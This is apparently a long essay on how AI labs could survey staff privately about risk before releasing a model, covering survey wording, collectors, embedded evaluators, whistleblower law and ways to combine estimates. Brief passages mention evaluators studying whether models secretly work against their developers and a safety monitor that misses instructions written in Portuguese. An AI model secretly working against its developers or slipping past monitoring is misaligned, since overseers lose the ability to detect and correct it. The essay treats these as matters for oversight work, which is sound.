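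On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the study's conclusions.

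Anthropic's staff had given a much larger number. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which they voted with emoji reactions and said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because a researcher may write code 12 times faster and then wait just as long for a model to train. The polls were also far from private, since colleagues can normally see who left a reaction in Slack and vote to match.

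The word "faster" can mean several things. In its May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how much less time a task takes) and value (how much more useful the resulting work is to the person, the team or its leaders). Somebody who uses AI to finish ten extra tasks that were hardly worth doing has gained a lot of speed but little value. In Anthropic's February survey, estimates of extra productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between jobs, but some may come from people measuring different things.

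### A better version of the question

Anthropic could have put its question to the 16 staff like this:

> Research work and Claude Opus 4.6
>
> The people deciding which safeguards this model needs will read your answers, and they have not made up their minds.
>
> Suppose five engineers work full time until 1 May 2026 on better tools and scaffolding for the model. Your team then gives it ten week-long tasks meant for a new entry-level researcher, with the same instructions and access a new researcher would get.
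>
> 1. What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that your team lead would find at least eight of the ten results as good as a new researcher's? You can use decimals, or write "I can't judge".
> 2. What is the best reason for a higher figure than yours, and for a lower one?
> 3. Roughly how many hours have you used the model, and for what?

This version replaces "drop-in replacement" with an observable event. The numbers are arbitrary, and a lab might prefer nine tasks out of ten, or a panel of judges instead of one team lead. These details matter less than having everyone answer about the same event. If some of the five had imagined an easier test than Anthropic intended, they would have noticed the mistake when they read a description like this, before they answered.

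Specifying five engineers until 1 May defines "modest". It also separates two issues that the original question combined, whether anyone will build the scaffolding and whether it would work. Someone who thinks it would work but that the company is too busy to build it could reasonably have answered the original question either way.

The percentage lets people report small risks, which matter when the possible harm is very large. Some will still write 50% when they mean they have no idea, so they need a separate way to say that. If the lab prefers fixed choices, perhaps because they make answers harder to trace, it should put most of the divisions at the low end, for example at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. It should also look at every figure, not just the average. If 15 people answer 2% and one answers 60%, the median is 2% and the mean is 5.6%, but the lab would learn most by finding out why that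 person is so worried.

A neutrally worded survey can still state its purpose. Staff who think speaking up is pointless have more reason to answer carefully if they know who will read the results. But they don't need to see the name of the safety level at stake, or a heading about what the company doesn't expect. It also helps to ask for reasons on both sides, because listing only what the model lacks will remind staff of its failures just before they estimate its abilities.

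The last question responds to METR's request for more detail on how much access participants had to the model and for how long. Heavy users have seen the best a model can do, but they may also like it most. If the lab records hours of use, it can include both heavy and light users and check whether they disagree.

Before sending out the form, the lab could ask three or four people who won't take part to explain the question in their own words. If they describe different events, the wording needs more work. This takes about an hour, and nobody has to defend an answer to their employer. The lab should then keep the wording the same from one model to the next where it can, so that a change in the numbers reflects a change in opinion and not in the form, and publish the wording alongside the results.

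The same rules apply to the broader question of whether a model is safe to release. "How likely is this model to cause serious harm?" leaves each person to decide what counts as serious, what period to consider, and what it means for a model to cause harm. A lab could instead ask for the chance that, within 12 months of release, investigators publicly conclude that attackers used the model to shut down a hospital, bank or power company for more than a day. One such event can't represent all the harm a model might do, so the lab would need to ask about a few, and add an open question about dangers the form leaves out.

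Percentages also help the employees described earlier who stay quiet until they have solid evidence. An engineer with an untested suspicion about a safeguard can write 3% and explain why, without claiming to have proved anything.

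## Choosing who collects and keeps the answers

Staff will want to know who reads their answers. Asch's experimenter could see what participants wrote but had no power over their careers. But lab staff often fear a superior, so hiding their answers only from teammates does little to protect them.

The person who sends the form may not be the one who collects the answers. If the head of safety sends it, human resources runs the survey account, and the chief executive can ask for the file, staff have three possible readers to worry about. Before promising anything, the lab should find out who can open the answers and who can order someone else to open them.

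### Five possible collectors

| Collector | Would staff trust it? | Could it judge the answers? | Could it see the lab's secrets? | Could it act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Not if they fear her | Yes, for her own team's work | Usually, for her own team | Can fix small problems but rarely delay a release |
| Internal safety team | Partly, since it answers to the same executives | Yes | Mostly | Can recommend a delay |
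| Board of directors | Depends on how close it is to the chief executive | Often not without help | Yes, but it relies on what managers show it | Can overrule the chief executive |
| Outside evaluator | Probably, if it doesn't depend on the lab | Yes, though it may lack context | Only what its contract allows | Can publish but not stop a release |
| Government body | Some will fear harming their employer | Varies widely | What the law or an agreement allows | Sometimes can investigate or fine |

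The internal safety team understands the answers and already has access to most of the secrets, but it often runs the tests and writes the risk report that staff may want to criticise. If it collected the answers, an engineer who thinks those tests were too easy would be complaining to the people who designed them.

A board has the most power inside the company, but the chief executive usually sits on it, and few directors can tell whether a comment about a gap in monitoring is alarming. The board could ask one non-executive director to receive the results, with a technical adviser to explain them.

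Staff may hold back from a government body for a different reason. Someone who doesn't fear her boss might still write 1% instead of 5% if she thinks the higher figure could start an investigation into her friends' work. Governments also differ in what they can do with an answer. The UK AI Security Institute has staff who can test advanced models but no legal power to block a release.

No collector in the table does well on everything, so dividing the job makes sense. An outsider could receive the answers and remove the names, the safety team could explain technical comments, and the board could receive the results. Only the outsider should have the names, since every handover is another chance for a leak.

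### Military ballots and aviation reports

US courts-martial use a procedure close to the one this exercise needs. A panel of service members, who may differ widely in rank, acts as the jury. They discuss the case openly and then vote by secret written ballot, as Article 51 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice requires. The junior member counts the votes, and the president of the panel, its most senior member, checks the count and announces the result to the others.

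A court-martial's secret ballot protects members from seniors in the room, and the Manual for Courts-Martial also forbids members from using their rank to control anybody's vote. Article 37 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice protects members afterwards by barring superiors from considering how someone performed on a panel when they write the reports that determine promotions. Labs could easily overlook this later protection. A lab can adopt a similar rule for performance reviews, although it would be hard to enforce against a manager who doesn't disclose his reasons.

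The secrecy is imperfect. The president handles the slips and might recognise someone's handwriting, and a unanimous result reveals every vote. Members write only a verdict, which helps, but if a lab also asked for reasons, the senior person would have much more to recognise.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences. When it set up a programme for reporting safety problems in 1975, it recognised that pilots might not want to confess to their regulator. Since 1976, NASA has therefore collected the reports on the FAA's behalf, because it has expertise in aviation but no power over pilots' licences.

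Pilots, air traffic controllers and others put their names and contact details on a detachable part of the form. NASA's analysts can call them with questions before sending that part back, removing other identifying details and adding the account to a database. The FAA's rules forbid it from using these reports to punish anybody, unless they concern accidents or crimes. NASA says it has received more than two million reports and has never revealed a reporter's identity.

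The reports are confidential at first, so NASA can ask follow-up questions, and become anonymous once NASA has returned the names. A lab could similarly ask an outside collector to keep names for two weeks and then delete them. But NASA receives reports from a whole country's airspace, whereas a lab may have only six people who know about a particular safeguard, so removing their names would do less to hide who wrote each answer.

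Pilots also have an incentive that lab staff lack, because a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous has done nothing wrong, so immunity gives her no reason to speak up. The lab has to give her another reason to take part, such as evidence that somebody read the last set of answers.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

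One kind of collector is an embedded evaluator, an independent outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Labs began to bring in such evaluators in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR this access.

METR's team has six members, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026). Anthropic gave them company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. This access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and, in most cases, details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic encouraged employees to share everything else with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. That should help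 people who keep quiet because they don't know what they are allowed to say.

METR (2025) reviewed an earlier risk report using non-public evidence, including interviews with key Anthropic employees. For its later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR also reviewed employee surveys, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

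It is unclear what confidentiality the 15 or so interviewees had. Anthropic's encouragement to share gives employees permission to talk, but it doesn't promise that METR will keep their names from management. The published terms mostly cover what METR may reveal to the public. An employee deciding how frank to be would need to know whether METR may tell her managers what she said, whether its notes include her name, and who keeps those notes when the team leaves. With so few interviewees, even an unattributed remark could be easy to trace. Unless METR or Anthropic clarifies this, readers can't assume that the interviews were confidential or treat them as proof that staff will confide in an outsider.

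OpenAI took a more limited approach. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI says the assessors can speak to the researchers and engineers responsible for the work they are assessing.

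Apollo can publish information based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule makes sense if it stops one person's mistake from becoming a published finding. A tip about a faulty monitor would still be useful, because Apollo could test the monitor itself.

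The rule works badly for private estimates of risk. If an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model will cause serious harm, Apollo can't independently confirm that she thinks so except by asking her again. It could ask OpenAI to attest to her view, but OpenAI would then learn that somebody holds it, and might guess who. An assessor working under these terms could use staff's doubts to decide what to investigate, but would struggle to report how many people have them.

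Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead gives each assessor the access it needs for a particular study.

### Doubts about the evaluators' independence

The most obvious weakness is the labs' control over what evaluators publish. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what falls into those categories. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's acceleration study, and said it did so to keep confidential details from helping competitors move faster.

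METR's main safeguard was its right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right and listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that something is missing. Redactions would be a particular problem for staff surveys, because comments about an unreleased model often contain many details a lab would want to remove. The lab could agree in advance never to redact the distribution of estimates or the number of people who refused to answer.

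Evaluators have published unwelcome conclusions under worse terms. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but 春夏冬 reports that they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and not to Anthropic's safeguards. METR (2026) was also free to criticise the survey of 16 staff. These cases show that Anthropic has tolerated criticism, but not what it would do if an evaluator wanted to publish, just before a release, that half the staff thought the model unsafe.

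Social ties may matter more to the people answering. In the September post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from a shared research centre that hosted some lab staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

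The October terms address part of this problem. METR can now publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. But an evaluator could still be a friend of an employee's manager. Some employees will talk more openly to someone they know, and others will worry that the conversation will be mentioned socially. A lab can deal with both by naming the people who will read the answers and offering an alternative to anyone who objects to any of them.

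Money is a bigger concern with another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded work, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). For now, an employee might reasonably expect Accenture to be careful about upsetting Anthropic's executives, because it has so much business at stake.

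Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. But in 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Embedded evaluators also work in a group with ranks, so they may need to write down their own judgements privately before they agree on a report.

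A trusted collector can also become an excuse for secrecy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. "We spoke to staff and were reassured" is such a judgement. An evaluator can protect respondents and still publish the questions, the range of estimates and how many people it asked.

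### Violations and opinions

Several laws give AI workers a protected way to report danger, but those channels may not suit a release survey. The laws mainly cover reports of wrongdoing or serious danger, while the survey mostly collects opinions. An employee who writes "We skipped a test that our published safety policy requires" is reporting a possible violation, but "I think there is a 4% chance that this safeguard fails within a year" is an opinion that someone could hold about a lab that is following every rule.

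California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering both. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities, or certain people inside the company, that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, as long as they reasonably believe it. Reports of violations of the law itself have the same protection. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

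Large developers must also let these employees report such concerns internally and anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A lab could borrow the monthly update for its surveys, since it helps counter the belief that speaking up is pointless.

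An engineer who estimates a 4% chance that a safeguard will fail probably can't count on this protection. She may not consider the danger substantial, and the section may not cover her if she doesn't work on safety. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but it concerns suspected legal violations.

New York and Illinois have AI safety laws that take effect at the start of 2027. Employees there can seek protection from retaliation under the states' general whistleblower laws, which cover reports of illegal conduct and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The Illinois AI law will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors may give staff another outsider to talk to, but checking whether a lab followed its policy doesn't establish whether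 the policy is good enough.

The European Union's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can use it anonymously and exchange messages with officials through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's rules against retaliation have covered these reports. Here too, an employee needs to suspect a breach, so a pessimistic estimate alone isn't grounds for a report.

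Labs also have their own reporting channels. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes one for suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic also prohibits retaliation. A lab that runs a private survey should promise in writing not to retaliate against staff for their opinions, because the law may not protect those opinions.

It should also plan for answers that report a violation or an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours under New York's new law. A collector who waits two weeks to read the answers could make the lab miss a deadline. The form should list where staff can report anything urgent, and somebody should read the comments the day they arrive.

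### Answers as legal evidence

If an employee writes down that a model might hurt people, a regulator or a court may one day read it. In October 2026 CBS News reported, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, including material on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios then reported, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. Neither report mentions staff surveys, but such a demand could cover a file of employees' private doubts about safeguards.

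A lab's lawyers may therefore advise it not to ask staff for written answers. If 12 of 40 employees wrote that a model was unsafe and it later caused harm, a lawyer suing the lab would show the jury that figure. But the lab could use the survey to show that it had looked for problems and acted on what it found. And staff will have expressed some of the same doubts in emails and chat messages, which investigators can also demand.

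Lawyers could also collect the answers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the company's chief lawyer had sent managers a confidential questionnaire about possible illegal payments abroad, and the tax authorities demanded the replies. The Supreme Court ruled that the replies were privileged because employees had written them to help the company get legal advice. The ruling protects what employees told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts, which investigators can still ask them about.

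Having lawyers collect the answers under attorney-client privilege is a poor fit for a release survey. A court might decide that the survey's main purpose was to inform a business decision, not to obtain legal advice. The privilege also belongs to the company, so executives could read the answers or disclose them regardless of the author's wishes. And Anthropic excludes privileged information from what it shares with METR, so sending staff's doubts through the lawyers could hide them from the evaluators who most need to see them.

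An outside collector can't promise complete secrecy either. Researchers for a Boston College oral history project interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland and promised to keep each recording secret until the person interviewed had died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting for the British authorities, demanded some of the interviews, and after two years of litigation the college had to hand over part of the material.

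Respondents' names are safest when no record of them remains. Under NASA's method, the agency returns the names, so it has none to hand over. A lab can have the collector delete names on a fixed schedule, but it has to set the schedule before there is any sign of an investigation or lawsuit, because deleting relevant records may be illegal once the lab expects one. Deniable answers offer some protection even if the names are kept.

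Staff should know all this before they write anything. A lab that followed the advice above might tell them:

> Only Dana Reyes, who works for an outside firm, will see your name. She may contact you with questions, and will delete your name after 14 days. She will not give it to anyone at this company, and your manager is not allowed to ask you what you wrote. A court or regulator could order her to hand over anything she still holds, and could order us to stop deleting records. If that happens, we will tell you unless the law forbids it.

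## Using the answers in a release decision

A lab should decide how it will use the answers in the release decision before anyone sees them. Otherwise, people who want to release the model can interpret the results to suit themselves. They could call it a small minority if four of 40 staff thought the model was dangerous, or say the form was confusing if 14 did.

### Fixing the rule first

A simple rule names a share of staff, a level of risk and a consequence. For example:

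> If at least 10% of the people who give an estimate put the chance of serious harm at 20% or more, the release waits until the safety team has replied in writing to each reason they gave. Everyone then has two working days to revise their estimate. The chief executive can release the model sooner, but must first explain why to the board in writing.

A written reply takes the lab little effort, so staff gain little by exaggerating to get one. It also shows staff that somebody read what they wrote. If the lab instead made a longer delay automatic, anyone who wanted a delay would have a reason to exaggerate.

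The rule has to specify how to count people who write "I can't judge". Suppose 50 people return the form, ten of them write that they can't judge, and four put the chance at 20% or more. Those four are 10% of the 40 people who gave estimates, so the rule applies. If the lab counts the ten as unworried, the share falls to four out of 50, or 8%, and the release goes ahead without a reply. The rule should also set a minimum number of estimates, because one worried person out of five is weak evidence about the rest of the staff.

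A vague rule, like Anthropic's expectation that a model above its research threshold would get many yes answers, leaves as much room for argument as no rule. The board could approve a more exact rule after checking that it gives sensible results on a few invented sets of answers. People are more likely to argue honestly about a rule when they don't yet know which side it will help.

### Combining 40 estimates

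Suppose 40 staff estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm within a year of release. Thirty say 1%, six say 5% and four say 30%. If the lab wants a single figure, it could use the median, which is 1%, or the mean, which is 4.5%.

The median, the middle answer when they are in order, is 1%. The plain mean is the sum of the answers divided by 40:

(30 × 1% + 6 × 5% + 4 × 30%) / 40 = 4.5%

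Many forecasters prefer to average log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 1% becomes 1/99 and 30% becomes 30/70. The lab takes the natural logarithm of each person's odds and averages them:

[30 × ln(1/99) + 6 × ln(5/95) + 4 × ln(30/70)] / 40 ≈ −3.973

Reversing the logarithm gives odds of about 0.0188, or a probability of about 1.8%.

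If the lab's limit is 3%, the model passes on the median and the log-odds but fails on the plain mean. If the limit is 1.5%, it passes only on the median. Someone who picks the method after seeing the answers can therefore determine whether the model passes.

The methods differ because each responds to different people, which is easier to see if some of the answers change.

| Method | Original answers | If the four highest answers were 60% | If the 30 lowest answers were 0.1% |
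|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Mean of log-odds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Plain mean | 4.5% | 7.5% | 3.8% |

The median doesn't reflect how worried the four are. Their answers make up two thirds of the plain mean, which hardly changes when everyone else becomes much more confident. The average of the log-odds is far more sensitive to whether the other 30 write 1% or 0.1%, although few people can tell such small risks apart.

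*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, argues for taking the plain mean of experts' probabilities. If one expert has taken all the available information into account but nobody can tell which one, the right answer is that mean. The essay also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. If a release could injure 1,000 people, the expected number of injuries is 1,000 times the probability, so it matters a lot whether the person who said 30% might be right.

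Commenters on the essay replied that medians and averaged log-odds had outperformed plain means on real questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. That is a good reason to use them for ordinary forecasts. But if a lab must have one number for the risk of a rare and severe outcome, the plain mean is the safer choice, because wrongly dismissing a warning could do far more harm than delaying a release by a week.

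No average works well when people hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose everyone started at 1%, and two of the six people who said 5% had each found a different fault, which multiplied their odds by about 5.2. If the two findings are independent, someone who knew about both should multiply the odds by 5.2 twice and reach about 22%. Every method in the table would combine two answers of 5% into 5%.

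A single answer can also distort an average. If one of the 30 people wrote 100% instead of 1%, the plain mean would jump from 4.5% to 7%. If that person wrote 0.000001% instead, the log-odds figure would fall from 1.8% to 1.3%, and an answer of exactly zero would make that figure impossible to calculate. Under the rule above, one person out of 40 can move the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

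Staff surveys about productivity raise the same problem. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that technical staff had estimated how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four times. A geometric mean averages logarithms, so it reduces the influence of very high answers. If three people answered 2, 2 and 16, the geometric mean would be 4 and the plain mean 6.7.

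Whichever figure the lab uses, somebody has to read the four high answers. Those four people may have tested a safeguard that the other 36 have only read about, or they may have misunderstood the question or all heard the same rumour. Their reasons should help the lab work out which. If one of them describes a fault and the safety team can reproduce it, the 30 answers of 1% lose most of their value, because the people who gave them probably didn't know about the fault.

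### Following up fairly

Some answers will need clarifying, and a lab can bias the result by choosing which ones to follow up on. Anthropic contacted only the five staff whose first answers about Claude Opus 4.6 implied more risk. Suppose four people in the invented survey misread the question. Two wrote 30% but meant 1%, and two wrote 1% but meant 30%. If the lab contacts only the people with high answers, the plain mean falls from 4.5% to about 3%. If it contacts everyone, the corrections cancel out and the mean stays at 4.5%.

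The same bias can affect claims staff make outside a survey. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some people at Anthropic said the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than or different from what people first thought. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims had introduced some selection bias. Nobody had checked in the same way whether other staff had overlooked a contribution.

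The fairest method is for the collector to send everyone the same message, and the lab shouldn't leave this to managers. The collector might write that the question was about harm within 12 months, including harm from a stolen copy of the model, and ask whether this changes anyone's estimate. People who answered confidentially can reply to the collector. If the answers are anonymous, each person can write the single-use code from the first form on the second, so the collector can match the two answers without learning any names.

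The collector may also need to ask a respondent about a comment, such as which language a safeguard failed in. This is reasonable as long as the collector asks about the facts and not whether the respondent really meant an estimate of 30%. The lab can then report how many people the collector contacted individually.

The first and revised answers should be published together, with the exact wording of the follow-up. If four people who said 30% all drop to 2%, readers can consider whether the clarification explains the change. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic was expected to correct the report, so METR wrote one review of the original and another that assumed the corrections, and listed the main differences in an appendix.

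### When staff misjudge their colleagues

In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. If 25 of 40 staff want to delay a release but each thinks only a few colleagues agree, they may all stay quiet, and their silence will seem to confirm that belief. A private survey can show that they are the majority, and reporting the result can correct the mistake.

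The clearest evidence that this can work comes from a very different setting. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same area, and each knew 15 of the others on average. They answered an anonymous survey on their phones, and the researchers turned every other chair round so that neighbours couldn't see the screens.

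In the survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their session would agree, and the researchers offered $20 for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men underestimated the true figure. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the actual results for their session.

Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Of the men who had not seen the results, 23.5% signed their wives up, compared with 32.0% of those who had. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and analysed replies from 381.

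| Outcome | Not shown the results | Shown the results |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment was not statistically significant, and the telephone survey relied on husbands' reports. But the men who had seen the results also continued to believe that more of their neighbours supported women working. They may have been mistaken originally because the subject rarely came up. In a separate survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found large misperceptions among men who seldom discussed it and very small ones among men who often did.

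A later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimated support for women working, but found a very different pattern for questions about the effect on families. So a lab shouldn't assume that staff who misjudge their colleagues' views on one question will misjudge them on another. The Institute for Gender and the Economy suggests that employers try new ways of reporting staff survey results, but says more research is needed on whether this would change behaviour as it did in Saudi Arabia.

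Some lab staff may already know that colleagues share their doubts, as most of the people who had kept quiet in Milliken and colleagues' study apparently did. Telling such staff that they are not alone would change little if they keep quiet because they fear their boss.

A lab can find out whether staff misjudge each other by also asking them what share of their colleagues they think will answer above 5%. In the invented survey the right answer is 10%, because only the four people who said 30% were above 5%. If the average guess is 2%, staff underestimate how many colleagues are seriously worried. If most of the 30 people who wrote 1% guess 60% or more, they wrongly think they are in the minority. That could easily happen at a lab whose leaders often warn about catastrophe.

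The collector should compare what people with high and low estimates guess about others' answers, because people tend to assume that others agree with them. In Riyadh, men who supported women working guessed on average that 18.7 of the 29 others did too, while men who opposed it guessed 13.4. Most people in both groups can guess too low, as they did there, but the gap between the groups' guesses may also show how little the groups talk to each other.

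Reporting the results can backfire when the worried staff really are a minority. If the lab announces that 30 of 40 people said 1%, the four who said 30% learn that they are outnumbered and may write a lower figure next time. The men in Riyadh mostly learned the opposite, that most others agreed with them. A lab can reduce this risk by publishing the minority's reasons and the safety team's reply alongside the totals, provided that the reasons don't identify anyone. It should publish only after all the answers for that release are in, so that the results don't influence them.

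### Objections to private and anonymous answers

Some critics think asking for anonymous answers makes the underlying problem worse. Batista (2017), in *The Problem with Anonymous Feedback*, accepts that anonymity is sometimes valuable, but points out that people who ask for it assume others are not being candid and can't be trusted to speak up. James Detert and Ethan Burris warned in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016 that offering anonymity can draw attention to the risks of speaking openly.

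This criticism is fair if a lab sends out an anonymous form only when a release is controversial. If everyone, including the chief executive, answers privately before every release, staff have less reason to see the form as a sign of what the lab thinks of them. Countries with secret ballots still let people say how they will vote, and the lab can likewise let staff sign their answers, but it should never ask anyone why they didn't.

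Anonymity also removes accountability, so people can use it to hurt rivals. *Are Anonymous Reviews Destructive?* (Wilkie, 2016) describes an Amazon system for commenting privately on colleagues that reportedly led to sabotage attempts. A release survey gives people less opportunity for this because its questions are about a model, not colleagues. But a team competing for the same computers might still exaggerate the model's dangers, and another might play them down to get its product out on time. Requiring a reason for any very high or very low estimate makes both harder. It also discourages careless answers, as does making the answers confidential instead of anonymous.

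Claims can be hard to check without their authors' names. "The monitoring doesn't work" is nearly useless if nobody can ask the author what she saw. The safety team can test a more specific claim, such as "the monitor misses instructions written in Portuguese", without knowing who wrote it. The form can include a question about what evidence would show that the respondent is right, and a collector who knows the names can ask for missing details.

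A more serious problem is that anonymity may increase criticism without improving decisions. Postmes and Lea's *Social processes and group decision making* combined 12 studies of 332 groups that discussed problems by computer, with names either shown or hidden. Anonymous groups made many more critical remarks (a correlation of 0.51, large by the usual standards of psychology), but anonymity had almost no correlation with decision quality (−0.02). In the three studies that measured perceived effectiveness, participants rated the anonymous system as less effective.

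The increase in criticism came mainly from groups whose members had met and could see each other, as is usually true of lab colleagues. But these groups were temporary and generally worked together for no more than 40 minutes, and their members had no career or financial stake in the outcome. They probably withheld useful information out of fear less often than lab staff would, so there was less to recover through anonymity.

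This may be partly because anonymous arguments persuade fewer people. In *The Eyes Have It*, McLeod, Baron and colleagues (1997) gave groups an investment decision in which members started with different pieces of information. Members with a minority opinion voiced their arguments most often when they were anonymous, but influenced others most when they were face to face. Postmes and Lea include this experiment in their review, so the two are not separate evidence. After a later experiment, McLeod (2000) argued in *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* that anonymity removes some tools of persuasion and makes a discussion harder to coordinate. Members of anonymous groups found ways to label each other, presumably to keep track of who was arguing what.

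These experiments hid names during the discussion, whereas lab staff would argue face to face before answering privately. The findings therefore apply most directly to a doubt that nobody dared to mention in the meeting and appears only on the form. Decision-makers may give such a doubt too little weight, so the rule should require a written reply to it. The collector could also ask a respected person who doesn't share the doubt to present it to the decision-makers and answer their questions as well as possible.

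### When a named expert carries more weight

Sometimes the decision-makers need to know who wrote an answer. If the engineer who built a monitor says that a model can evade it, her experience is part of the evidence. An anonymous comment that "someone familiar with the monitor" has doubts could come from her or from somebody who once read its documentation. If the decision-makers know who she is, she can also show them what she found, correct misunderstandings, and say what would change her mind.

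Open dissent counts for more when the dissenter has something to lose. A manager who asks to delay his own team's launch has less reason to exaggerate than someone who risks nothing. But avoiding that risk doesn't make an unsigned warning insincere, since the lab offered its author privacy because she might be afraid to speak openly.

Anonymity may also offer little protection to an expert if only two people understand the safeguard she criticised. The collector can explain this to her privately and ask whether she is willing to speak under her own name, but she must be free to refuse.

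Attaching a famous name to an estimate can also distort the decision, which is another reason for a chief scientist to keep his estimate to himself until everyone has answered. He can then defend it in person to the people deciding on the release.

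## Checking whether private answers are more candid and more accurate

Suppose 10% of a lab's staff voice serious concern about a release when they answer aloud, and 25% do when they answer privately. Staff express more concern in private, but their private answers may not be more candid (closer to what they really think) or more accurate (closer to what will happen). Checking candor requires different evidence from checking accuracy.

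| Claim about private answers | What the lab has to compare | What could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| More worried | Answers from similar groups who answered in different ways | The groups may have heard different things |
| More candid | What people say with what they know or believe | Nobody can observe a belief directly |
| More accurate | Forecasts with later events | Luck can decide the result when there are only a few events |

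People can become more worried without becoming more candid. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports anonymous polls taken before and after a Harvard University lecture event. Among the 89 people who answered both polls, the mean estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Both polls were anonymous, so greater secrecy can't explain the increase. A lab could mistake a similar change for candor if staff saw a bad test result between giving spoken answers on Monday and private ones on Friday.

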